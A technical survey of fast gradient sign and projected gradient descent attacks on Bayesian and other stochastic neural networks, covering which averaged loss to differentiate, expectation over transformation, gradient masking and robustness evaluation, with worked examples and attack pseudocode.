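# Fast gradient sign attacks on stochastic neural networks: averaging over weight samples and detecting gradient masking

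## The fast gradient sign method and networks with random weights

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For an image classifier, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), is one of the oldest ways to make such an input and requires little computation compared with most others. The attacker computes how the model's loss, the error score minimized during training, changes with each input value, then moves every value by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss.

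Basic FGSM assumes a network with fixed weights, and so one gradient per input. Some networks, mainly Bayesian neural networks, draw their weights at random each time they make a prediction. Each draw has its own gradient, and the attacker has to combine them. Researchers disagree about how well these networks resist the attack. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued that averaging over the weights protects a Bayesian network, and reported supporting experiments. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, traced earlier evidence of this sort to implementation errors, and found that none of the Bayesian networks they trained could withstand even fairly simple attacks.

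### Deriving the step

Write x for the input, y for its correct label and L(x, y) for the loss. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker holds the weights still and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead, which the same backpropagation routine supplies. Call that gradient g, with one entry per input coordinate. For a small change δ, the first-order expansion of the loss is

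$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i .$$

The attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε, the perturbation radius. Because this limit applies to every coordinate separately, and the sum has one term per coordinate, the attacker can maximise it term by term. The product of g_i and δ_i can never exceed ε|g_i|, and it reaches that value when δ_i has size ε and the same sign as g_i. So the best step for the linearised loss, and the gain it brings, are

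$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \text{gain} = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| .$$

A three-pixel image shows the arithmetic. Take a logistic regression, which computes a score z = 4x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 2 and turns it into a probability for class 1 with the usual S-shaped function. The image is (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), and its true class is 1. The score is 0.4, the probability of class 1 is 0.599, and the loss (the negative logarithm of that probability) is 0.513. With ε = 0.1 the attack looks like this:

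| Pixel | Value | Weight | Loss gradient | Step | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4 | −1.61 | −0.1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −2 | +0.80 | +0.1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1 | −0.40 | −0.1 | 0.70 |

The score falls by 0.1 × (4 + 2 + 1) = 0.7, to −0.3. The probability of class 1 drops to 0.426, so the model now picks the wrong class. The loss rises by 0.341, more than the 0.281 the formula predicts, because it curves upwards. Even so, no other point within the limits gives a higher loss, because the loss depends on the input only through a linear score. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, FGSM is exact for logistic regression.

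The third pixel moves as far as the first, although its gradient is a quarter of the size, because the step uses only the gradient's sign. A gradient entry of one billionth still moves its pixel by the full step, and only an entry of exactly zero leaves its pixel unchanged.

The method's effect grows with the number of inputs. For a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the sign step shifts the score by εmn, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. A random pattern of plus and minus ε shifts the score much less because most of its contributions cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of n. If the weights are all about the same size, the sign step moves the score of a 784-pixel image about 28 times as far as a typical random pattern does. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 and pixel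 values from 0 to 1. A shallow classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4%.

In deep networks the linear approximation holds only close to the starting point. Many of these networks are piecewise linear, meaning they compute a different linear function in each region of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight line from an image to its FGSM counterpart and found that it crosses many such regions, more densely than lines in random directions do. The gradient at the original image can therefore be a poor guide by the end of the step. Pixels must also stay within their valid range, so attack libraries offer to clip the result, as *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes, and a clipped pixel changes by less than the full ε.

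### Projected gradient descent

The obvious repair is to take smaller steps and look at the gradient again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the attack as an optimisation problem, namely to find the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. FGSM is a one-step attempt at it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes many steps of size α:

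$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right).$$

The method is called "descent" because the attacker moves downhill on the negative of the loss. The symbol Π stands for projection back into the allowed set. With a limit of ε per coordinate, this means clipping any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit. With α = 0.04, the first pixel of the example moves from 0.50 to 0.46 and 0.42, then stops at 0.40 because the next step would have taken it to 0.38. PGD ends where FGSM does in this example because the signs of the gradient never change. In a deep network the signs do change between steps, and PGD can change direction with them.

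An attacker can also start PGD from a random point inside the allowed set, repeat it from many such points, and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues did this from 100,000 starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. But their networks had fixed weights and usable gradients, so the conjecture has little bearing on a network whose computed gradient is zero or mostly noise.

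### Networks that draw their weights

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, define a stochastic classifier as a function f(x, Θ) of the input and a random vector Θ. Its prediction is the expected output over Θ, and the predicted class is the one with the highest expected value. Nobody can usually compute this expectation exactly. The system instead draws S sets of weights, runs the input through the network once with each set, and averages:

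$$f^{S}(x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f(x, \theta_s).$$

Suppose there are two classes, and three draws of the weights give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7. The mean is 0.67, so the system classifies the image as "cat". Three new draws might give 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 for the same image, and their mean of 0.47 would put it in the other class. With few draws, the decision boundary moves from one use to the next.

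Randomised defences can disturb the input or the intermediate features as well as the parameters, and *Faults That Fortify* (2026) classifies them on this basis. The method it proposes adds randomness by running the graphics processor at a reduced voltage, but only during training. The trained network always gives the same output for the same input, so it is not stochastic in the sense used here.

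A Bayesian neural network (BNN) gets its distribution over weights from Bayes' rule. One starts with a prior p(w), which states how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data. The likelihood p(D|w) measures how well that setting fits the training data D. Their product, rescaled so that it sums to one, is the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\, p(w), \qquad p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw .$$

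The integral on the right is the prediction averaged over all settings of the weights, with each setting counted in proportion to its posterior probability. Ordinary training keeps only one setting. For a neural network, neither the posterior nor the integral has a closed form, so practitioners use one of several methods to obtain samples of the weights.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape shaped by the posterior density, and records the position at intervals. If the simulation runs long enough, the recorded positions are samples from the true posterior. This takes an enormous amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) report that one sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and they spread the work over 512 specialised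 processors.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, often an independent bell curve for each weight. An optimiser adjusts the centres and widths of these curves to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the simpler distribution is from the posterior. Sampling then takes very little computation, but the simpler distribution can miss features of the posterior, such as several separate clusters of good weights.

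Dropout is a training method that switches off a random subset of a network's units at each pass. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that training this way amounts to a form of variational inference. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on at test time, runs the input through the network T times and averages the results.

These methods differ considerably in how closely they approximate the true posterior. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) lists several criticisms of dropout, including doubts that it is Bayesian at all and poor results in comparisons with true posteriors. HMC is the usual reference standard, but Feng and colleagues put its practical limit at a few hundred thousand parameters, though Carbone and colleagues ran it on about 1.8 million. Separate HMC runs also don't fully agree. On CIFAR-10, a standard set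 of small photographs, Izmailov and colleagues found that about 91% of the predicted probabilities did well on a convergence check, while some individual weights failed it badly. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) found, using the same samples, that the runs differed by up to 8% in accuracy on some kinds of corrupted image.

An attacker targets whatever distribution the deployed system samples from, so how closely that distribution approximates the posterior hardly matters to them. It does matter for the claim that Bayesian inference itself makes a network robust, because a result for dropout may not hold for HMC, or vice versa.

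Averaging the predictions of several networks gave little protection against adversarial examples in a 2014 test by Goodfellow and colleagues. They trained twelve networks from different random starts. The averaged prediction was wrong on 91.1% of adversarial digits when they attacked the whole ensemble, and on 87.9% when they attacked a single member. Averaging might have helped more if each network had different weaknesses, but the networks evidently shared most of the input directions in which they were vulnerable. However, the twelve networks were fixed, and the attacker knew all of them.

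### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies an attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of any defence, because nobody could refute a claim of robustness without one. Here the attacker aims to cause any misclassification and may change each input coordinate by up to ε.

In the white-box setting, the attacker knows everything about how the system works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, make one exception for randomised defences, where the attacker knows the distribution of the test-time randomness but not the values that will be drawn. For a BNN, this means that the attacker can draw as many weight samples as the budget allows, called attack samples, and compute gradients through each. The system then classifies the altered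 input with new weight samples, called prediction samples, which the attacker has not seen.

Carlini and colleagues defend this exception with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, by which the method is public and only a small key is secret. A legitimate secret has to be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Fresh draws at each prediction meet both requirements. A single random vector that the defender chooses once and adds to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. By the same reasoning, a BNN that always predicts with one stored list of weight samples is a fixed ensemble with no secret, and a white-box attacker may use the same list.

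In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) build gradient attacks that need only samples from the predictive distribution of a Bayesian classifier or regression model. The samples can come from an HMC-style simulation or a variational approximation. One of their baselines is an FGSM-like attack that estimates the gradient once, by sampling, and takes a single signed step.

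### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

A network is robust at an input if it classifies that input correctly under every allowed perturbation. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of inputs at which the network is robust. Computing this exactly is intractable in general, and for the usual perturbation sets it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks.

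A successful attack shows that the network is not robust at that input, but a failed attack does not show that it is robust, because an attack tests only the perturbations it finds and a better one might succeed. Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and FGSM breaks 200 of them. The robust accuracy is then at most 75%. If PGD breaks another 300, the bound falls to 45%, so the FGSM bound was at least 30 points too high. Evaluations should therefore run several attacks and count an input as robust only if it survives all of them. Certification methods prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, which is often far below the true value.

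The gap can be large even against PGD. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports a difference of more than 22 percentage points between the bounds from a PGD attack and a stronger attack on an MNIST network that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). Testing with random noise cannot replace an attack. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, which a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing.

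A stochastic network may misclassify an altered image on one run and not on the next, so an evaluator must choose how to define a successful attack. One option is to check whether the mean prediction over a very large number of weight draws is wrong. Another is to measure how often a prediction from S fresh draws is wrong. The two can give different figures for the same network, so a reported robust accuracy means little without the number of prediction samples used.

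### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network has adversarial examples but its gradients do not lead the attacker to them. The worst case for an evaluator is an attack that fails for this reason on a network with many adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues stress that masking can stop an attack without shrinking the set of successful perturbations. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" only for masking that follows from the design of a defence, and they describe three kinds.

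Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some operation in the network has no useful derivative, or because the arithmetic is numerically unstable. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few levels before classifying, tiny changes to the input almost never change the output. The computed gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, even though a slightly larger change would move a pixel to the next level. Athalye and colleagues get round this by leaving the forward pass unchanged and replacing the operation with a smooth approximation in the backward pass.

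Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation, for instance when a defence runs an optimisation loop on the input before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the steps, so the gradient shrinks to almost zero when many of them are small and becomes too large to use when many are large. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by rewriting the problem in other variables.

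Random weights directly produce stochastic gradients. Suppose the loss gradient at one pixel is +5 for a quarter of the weight draws and −1 for the rest. The mean is +0.5, so the attack should increase the pixel's value, but an attacker who uses a single draw will decrease it three times out of four. Expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses this by attacking the average behaviour of the randomised model, using a gradient estimated from many draws. EOT does not specify whether to average the losses or the predictions, and the two give different gradients for common loss functions.

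Athalye and colleagues examined nine ICLR 2018 defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. Randomised defences are still difficult to evaluate. Croce and colleagues excluded randomised classifiers from their public leaderboard on the grounds that EOT is often effective but sometimes insufficient, and that noise in the gradient estimates weakens standard attacks. A BNN can suffer from several kinds of masking at once, since its gradients differ between weight samples and each may also be vanishingly small where the network's prediction is very confident. Evaluators therefore need separate tests to distinguish a robust network from a masked one.

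## Which loss to differentiate when the weights are random

An attacker who combines many weight draws into one gradient can average the losses, the probabilities, the logits (the raw class scores that softmax turns into probabilities), or the weights themselves. This choice can change the sign of the gradient at a pixel, and therefore the direction in which FGSM moves that pixel.

### Five candidate losses

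Let θ₁ to θ_S be the attack samples, z(x, θ) the logits and f(x, θ) the class probabilities. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class y. The attacker can then differentiate any of these with respect to the input:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{One posterior sample:}\quad & L\big(f(x,\theta_1),\,y\big) \\
\text{Average loss:}\quad & \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} L\big(f(x,\theta_s),\,y\big) \\
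\text{Loss of the average:}\quad & L\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} f(x,\theta_s),\,y\Big) \\
\text{Averaged logits:}\quad & L\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} z(x,\theta_s)\Big),\,y\Big) \\
\text{Posterior-mean network:}\quad & L\big(f(x,\mathbb{E}[\theta]),\,y\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Using a single posterior sample takes little compute, but it gives the gradient of one network that the deployed system will probably never draw again. Researchers have sampled the gradient since at least 2017, when *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* ran FGSM on BNNs with the negative log-likelihood as its loss. Single-sample attacks are still used, though, and Feng and colleagues found one in the published evaluation of a Bayesian defence.

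*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) compares three ways to attack several fixed networks at once: averaging their losses, their predicted probabilities or their logits. It recommends averaging logits because they capture the logarithmic relations between the predicted probabilities. That may suit an attacker who wants to fool each of several networks, but a BNN normally averages probabilities, and the two averages can predict different classes. Suppose three weight draws in a two-class problem give the true class a logit lead of +2, +2 and −5. The mean lead is −0.33, so the averaged logits predict the wrong class. The true class's probabilities are 0.88, 0.88 and 0.01, which average 0.59, so the deployed model is still right and an attacker who checked only the averaged logits would stop too early.

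The main argument for the loss of the average is that it applies the loss to the same quantity the deployed BNN uses to choose a class. If the deployed system combines its draws differently, the target should change too. Some systems average logits, and for them the fourth option is right. If a system draws only one set of weights per query, its expected loss is the average loss. Even then, the average loss is a crude guide to how often the system errs, because one very wrong network can raise it without making any new mistakes.

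Other systems classify by vote. Randomised smoothing, for example, is a defence that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class the network picks most often. A vote count has no useful gradient, so in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) attacked the mean probabilities instead. They found that the resulting examples also fooled the voting classifier.

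### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, devised expectation over transformation (EOT) for physical objects. An image that fools a classifier from one camera position often fails from another. They treated rotation, lighting, noise and similar changes as a random function t applied to the altered image x′, and looked for an image that would succeed on average over t. Their attack was targeted, meaning that it aimed at one particular wrong class, and it maximised

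$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))\big]$$

minus a penalty for visible change. At each step they drew new transformations, differentiated through them and averaged the results. They tested 1,000 altered photographs under 1,000 random transformations each, and the classifier chose the target class 96.4% of the time on average. They also printed a turtle in 3D that the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

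The later study of obfuscated gradients by Athalye and colleagues applied the idea to randomised defences. There the attacker optimises the expected output of the classifier, and the method rests on the identity

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big].$$

For a BNN, the random weights take the place of the random transformation. The identity lets the attacker average the gradients of the *outputs*. Averaging the gradients of the *losses* gives a different result, because cross-entropy takes a logarithm, and the logarithm of a mean differs from the mean of the logarithms. The original EOT objective, for physical objects, was a mean of logarithms, while the later one is an expected output. A reader therefore cannot tell from "we used EOT" which gradient an evaluation used.

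Attack libraries can also obscure which loss is being differentiated. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes an EOT wrapper that averages predictions and gradients separately over random transformations of the input. If these are gradients of the cross-entropy loss, an FGSM attack built on the wrapper uses the gradient of the average loss, even though the wrapper returns mean predictions. An evaluator has to read the code or check the gradient by hand on a small case.

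### How the two gradients weight the samples

Write p_s for the probability that sample s gives to the true class, and ℓ_s = −log p_s for its loss. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla \ell_s = -\frac{\nabla p_s}{p_s}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla p_s = -p_s \nabla \ell_s .$$

The loss of the average is −log of the mean of the p_s. Differentiating it and substituting the second expression gives

$$\nabla\Big(-\log \frac{1}{S}\sum_s p_s\Big) = -\frac{\sum_s \nabla p_s}{\sum_r p_r} = \sum_s \frac{p_s}{\sum_r p_r}\, \nabla \ell_s .$$

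The gradient of the cross-entropy loss of the averaged prediction is a weighted mean of the per-sample loss gradients, with each weight proportional to the probability that the sample gives to the true class. The gradient of the average loss is (1/S) Σ ∇ℓ_s, with equal weights.

Suppose three weight samples assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 to the true class. Raising the value of one pixel changes these probabilities at rates of +0.2, +0.2 and −0.1.

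| Sample | Probability of true class | Rate of change | Loss gradient | Weight in average loss | Weight in loss of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.2 | −0.22 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.9 | +0.2 | −0.22 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | +1.00 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Weighted sum | | | | +0.19 | −0.16 |

The mean probability of the correct class is 0.633 and rises by 0.1 for each unit that the pixel rises, so an attacker should lower the pixel. FGSM does this when it differentiates the loss of the average, which has a negative gradient, but it raises the pixel when it differentiates the average loss, which has a positive gradient. If the rates hold over a step of 0.1, the first attack lowers the mean probability to 0.623, while the second raises it to 0.643 and makes the model more correct. The second attack still increases the average loss from 0.838 to 0.858, so an evaluator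 who logs only that loss would think the attack was working.

The trouble comes from sample 3, which already gets the image wrong. With two classes, let m_s be the lead of the true class in logits. The gradient of the loss is then

$$\nabla \ell_s = -(1-p_s)\,\nabla m_s .$$

The factor (1 − p_s) is 0.9 for the fooled network and 0.1 for each of the other two, so the average loss gives the fooled network nine times as much influence per unit of change in the logits. Attacking that network further gains very little, because its probability for the true class can fall by at most 0.1. The loss of the average multiplies the factor by p_s, making it proportional to p_s(1 − p_s). This gives the most weight to networks with p_s near 0.5 and almost none to those with p_s near 0 or 1.

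Taking many small steps does not fix this. In the example, each step along the gradient of the average loss makes the fooled network more wrong and the other two more right, so the fooled network contributes even more to the next gradient.

The two losses can give different FGSM steps only at pixels where the samples' loss gradients differ in sign. Both formulas average these gradients with positive weights, so if all the gradients at a pixel have the same sign, both averages have that sign too and FGSM moves the pixel identically under either loss. The choice of loss therefore matters little for a narrow posterior whose samples behave alike, but it can matter a great deal for a diverse one, and diversity is what people usually hope will make a BNN robust.

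### Jensen's inequality

The negative logarithm is a convex function, so Jensen's inequality applies:

$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_s p_s\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \big(-\log p_s\big).$$

The average loss is never below the loss of the average. In the three-sample example, the two values are 0.838 and 0.457. An attacker who wants to cause any misclassification tries to raise the loss, but raising the average loss doesn't guarantee that the loss of the average rises, because the first is only an upper bound on the second. In the example, the average loss rises while the loss of the average falls.

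In a targeted attack, by contrast, the attacker *minimises* the loss for the target class. The averaged loss is an upper bound on the loss of the averaged probabilities, so pushing it down also limits how large that loss can be. *CAAD 2018* (2018) uses this inequality in a targeted attack on six image classifiers. It minimises the averaged loss because the loss of the averaged probabilities couples all the networks inside one logarithm, which makes it hard to optimise. Weighting the networks' losses equally also helps here, because the largest gradients come from networks that still give the target class a low probability, so the attack concentrates on the networks it has yet to fool. The same reasoning applies to the original EOT objective, which is also a targeted average loss. The problem arises when someone flips the sign of that objective to make an untargeted attack.

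Feng and colleagues recommend using the loss of the average to attack stochastic models, at least when the loss is convex, and call the average loss a weaker attack. This is true if the attacker can solve the maximisation exactly. With two classes, the perturbation that maximises the loss of the average also minimises the true class's mean probability, so it flips the prediction if any allowed perturbation does. But neither FGSM nor PGD solves the maximisation exactly, and a single signed step can overshoot on a curved loss whichever gradient it follows.

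With three or more classes, maximizing cross-entropy can also miss a misclassification. A perturbation that gives mean probabilities of 0.40 for the true class and 0.30 for each of two others has a higher cross-entropy than one that gives 0.42 for the true class and 0.45 and 0.13 for the others, but only the second causes a misclassification. It is worth running the attack again with a loss that compares the true class's mean probability with the highest mean probability among the other classes.

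Experiments that isolate the choice of average are scarce. Salman and colleagues call the distinction crucial in practice for smoothed classifiers, where Cohen and colleagues had earlier tried an attack based on the average loss and found it ineffective. Smoothed classifiers randomize the input, so the result carries over to random weights only by analogy. On BNNs, Feng and colleagues found that the code for Carbone and colleagues' experiments averaged loss gradients, but they corrected other faults at the same time, so their figures do not show how much of the difference came from the averaging.

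The average loss does not always perform badly. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) tests an ensemble of four adversarially trained networks. Its main evaluation treats the whole ensemble as one differentiable model, and an appendix tries attacks that treat the four networks as separate. Among those attacks, using the mean loss worked best. It was slightly better than picking a random member at each step, given enough steps, and significantly better than using the largest of the four losses. Clipping each network's loss weakened the attack, although it would seem a natural way to stop a fooled network from dominating. However, these four fixed networks all had the same kind of training and may have disagreed less than samples from a wide posterior would.

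### When the two gradients coincide

If the loss is linear in the outputs, the loss of the mean equals the mean of the losses, and so do the gradients. Däubener and Fischer give the margin for a fixed class as an example. For a chosen wrong class c, that loss is

$$L = f_c(x,\theta) - f_y(x,\theta),$$

and it makes no difference whether the attacker averages before or after taking it.

A margin loss must use the same wrong class c for every weight sample. Many implementations use whichever wrong class scores highest in each sample, and because the maximum is not linear, the average of these margins can differ from the margin of the mean prediction. Suppose one sample gives classes A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, another gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and A is correct. A per-sample margin pushes the first network towards B and the second towards C. The mean prediction is 0.5, 0.25 and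 0.25, and the attacker would do better to push both networks towards the same wrong class. The safe procedure is to compute the mean prediction, choose c from it, and hold c fixed while differentiating. Since the runner-up can change during a long attack, PGD should choose c again at each step.

It also matters whether f stands for probabilities or logits. A fixed-class margin is linear in the logits, so averaging before or after computing it gives the same result. Either way, the attack targets the averaged logits. The deployed model averages probabilities instead, which can give a different prediction, as the example with leads of +2, +2 and −5 showed.

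The gradients also coincide when there is only one attack sample, or when every sample gives the true class the same probability, which makes the weights p_s equal.

### Bias, and attacks on the whole predictive distribution

With finitely many samples, the gradient of the loss of the average is a ratio of two estimates, −Σ∇p_s divided by Σp_s. Each sum divided by S is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over many repetitions, but the ratio is biased. Salman and colleagues' strongest attacks used this ratio. They also tried an unbiased estimator that doesn't require gradients of the network, which multiplies each output by the noise that produced it and averages the products. That attack was quite weak, and they suspected that the estimator's variance was too high.

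For FGSM, this bias is harmless. The denominator is one positive number shared by every pixel, so it cannot change any sign. The sign step depends only on the sum of the probability gradients, and

$$\delta = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_s \nabla p_s\Big)$$

is the same attack without the logarithm. Sampling noise in that sum can still flip a sign, but no debiasing method would cure that.

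Bias becomes a more serious matter when the attacker wants to control more than one class probability. Arce and colleagues consider an attacker who tries to turn the whole predictive distribution into a chosen one, π_A. They minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and its gradient is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_A}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\nabla_x\, p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]}\right].$$

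If π_A puts all its weight on one class, this expression is the gradient of the loss of the average for that class. If π_A spreads its weight over several classes, the expression is a sum of ratios with different denominators, and errors in those denominators can change the sign of the sum.

Multilevel Monte Carlo removes the bias in the ratio estimate of the gradient by randomising the number of samples. The attacker draws a level at random, with high levels less likely, and each level up doubles the number of weight samples. At the lowest level, the attacker computes the ratio. At any other level, the attacker computes the ratio from all the samples and from each half, then subtracts the mean of the two half-sample ratios from the full-sample ratio. Dividing the result by the probability of drawing that level gives one estimate. In expectation, the lowest-level ratio and the differences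 add up to the exact gradient, because each difference supplies the correction that doubling the sample would have made. The method takes more computation, and an attacker who only wants the sign for one class has no reason to use it.

They treat a point prediction, such as a predicted price, differently. The attacker minimises the squared distance between the mean prediction and a chosen value. The gradient of this loss is a product of two expectations, which they estimate from independent samples because using the same draws for both would bias the estimate.

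On a Bayesian linear regression with two inputs, the one-step FGSM-like baseline did about as well as the iterative attack up to a radius of 0.3, as expected when the gradient of the mean prediction is the same everywhere. The other test used a small BNN that predicts wine quality from 11 measurements. In it, a winery misreports its measurements to raise the expected value of a bottle from about 1.4 to 3. The iterative attack reached the target at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, while the one-step baseline needed a larger radius and was less stable.

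*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) also goes beyond one step. It applies one-step and 50-step PGD, again limited in Euclidean distance, to BNNs trained by variational inference. It reports the negative log-likelihood under attack as well as the accuracy, which is useful because the loss can rise a long way before any predicted class changes. For a BNN, the negative log-likelihood should be computed from the mean prediction, because averaging the per-sample losses would inflate it by the gap in Jensen's inequality.

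### One network at the posterior mean

All the sampled attacks need S forward and backward passes for each gradient. In *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) propose to avoid this by attacking one ordinary network whose weights are the posterior means, then giving the resulting image to the BNN. For Monte Carlo dropout, this roughly means switching dropout off and rescaling the weights, as standard dropout networks do at test time.

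They trained small convolutional networks by variational inference on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. The networks classified 95.6% and 72.0% of clean test images correctly, which is fairly low for these datasets. Many of the networks were so confident that the probability of the correct class reached 1 in the computer's arithmetic, leaving no gradient. The team therefore replaced cross-entropy with a margin between logits. (An untargeted attack should leave this margin unclipped. If one takes the largest wrong logit minus the true logit and clips it at zero, the result is constant on every correctly classified image.)

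When the BNN used 50 samples for prediction, FGSM on the posterior-mean network was about as strong as FGSM with five posterior samples on MNIST and seven on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST it took 88 milliseconds per batch, against 366 for the five-sample attack, hence the claim that the method uses 4.2 times fewer resources. The saving was larger on Fashion-MNIST, at 107 milliseconds against 700. PGD with five posterior samples per step was stronger than the posterior-mean attack on both datasets, but took 3,184 milliseconds on MNIST.

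They also compared gradient signs on 1,000 MNIST images, using the gradient from 100 posterior samples as the reference. The posterior-mean network's gradient matched the reference sign on about 70% of entries, more than gradients from one, five or ten samples did. If agreement did not depend on entry size, a step with 70% of its signs right would achieve only 40% of the first-order gain, because each wrong sign cancels a right one. The actual shortfall is probably smaller, because signs are most likely to be wrong for entries near zero.

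The shortcut did not work as well with PGD, which overfitted to the single network and produced images that transferred worse to the BNN. The shortcut may be most useful for defenders who generate adversarial examples during training. On MNIST, training with it took 134 seconds, compared with 1,067 seconds for ten-sample PGD. Only PGD with five or ten samples gave consistently more robust models.

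A single network can represent a posterior badly if the posterior has several separate clusters. Take a tiny network that computes w₂ tanh(w₁x). The weights (2, 2) and (−2, −2) give the same function, because the two minus signs cancel. If the posterior puts half its mass near each, the mean weights are (0, 0), and the network with those weights outputs zero for every input, so its gradient is zero everywhere. The posterior-mean network therefore gives the attacker no direction, even though every posterior sample is easy to attack. Larger networks have many such symmetries, since swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves the function unchanged. The experiments used a variational posterior with one bell curve per weight, which avoids this problem because it has a single centre. HMC samples may not avoid it, particularly if they come from several runs.

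Attacking the posterior-mean network can fail even when the posterior has a single cluster, if that cluster is wide, because a nonlinear network's output at the mean weights differs from its mean output. A failed attack on this network is therefore poor evidence of robustness, but a successful one counts as much as any other if the BNN itself misclassifies the image.

### The recommended attack

The pseudocode below attacks the loss of the average. With T = 1, α = ε and no random start, it becomes FGSM. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

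```
ATTACK(x, y, eps, alpha, T, S):
    x_adv = x                          # for PGD: add uniform noise

# in [-eps, eps], then clip to [0, 1]
    repeat T times:
        draw new weights w_1, ..., w_S
        for s = 1, ..., S:
            logp_s = log_softmax(logits(x_adv, w_s))

        # log of the mean probability, for each class
        logp_mean = logsumexp over s of (logp_s) - log(S)

        loss  = -logp_mean[y]
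        g     = gradient of loss with respect to x_adv
        x_adv = x_adv + alpha * sign(g)
        x_adv = clip(x_adv, x - eps, x + eps)
        x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)
    return x_adv

STILL_CORRECT(x_adv, y, P):
    draw new weights v_1, ..., v_P     # prediction samples
    p_mean = mean over j of softmax(logits(x_adv, v_j))
    return argmax(p_mean) == y
```

Logsumexp sums the probabilities in log form, which prevents very small ones from rounding to zero. Automatic differentiation then produces the weights p_s / Σp_r without extra code. The softmax must appear only once between the logits and the loss, so a model that already outputs probabilities needs a plain logarithm instead of log_softmax.

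Memory can be a problem, because differentiating the mean all at once requires storing the intermediate values of all S networks. An attacker can instead run the S forward passes first, keep only the values of log p_s, and use them to compute the weight for each network's gradient. The attacker then runs the networks again one at a time, adding each weighted loss gradient to a running total. This gives the same gradient but requires a second set of forward passes. Both rounds must use the same sampled network weights, including the same dropout masks.

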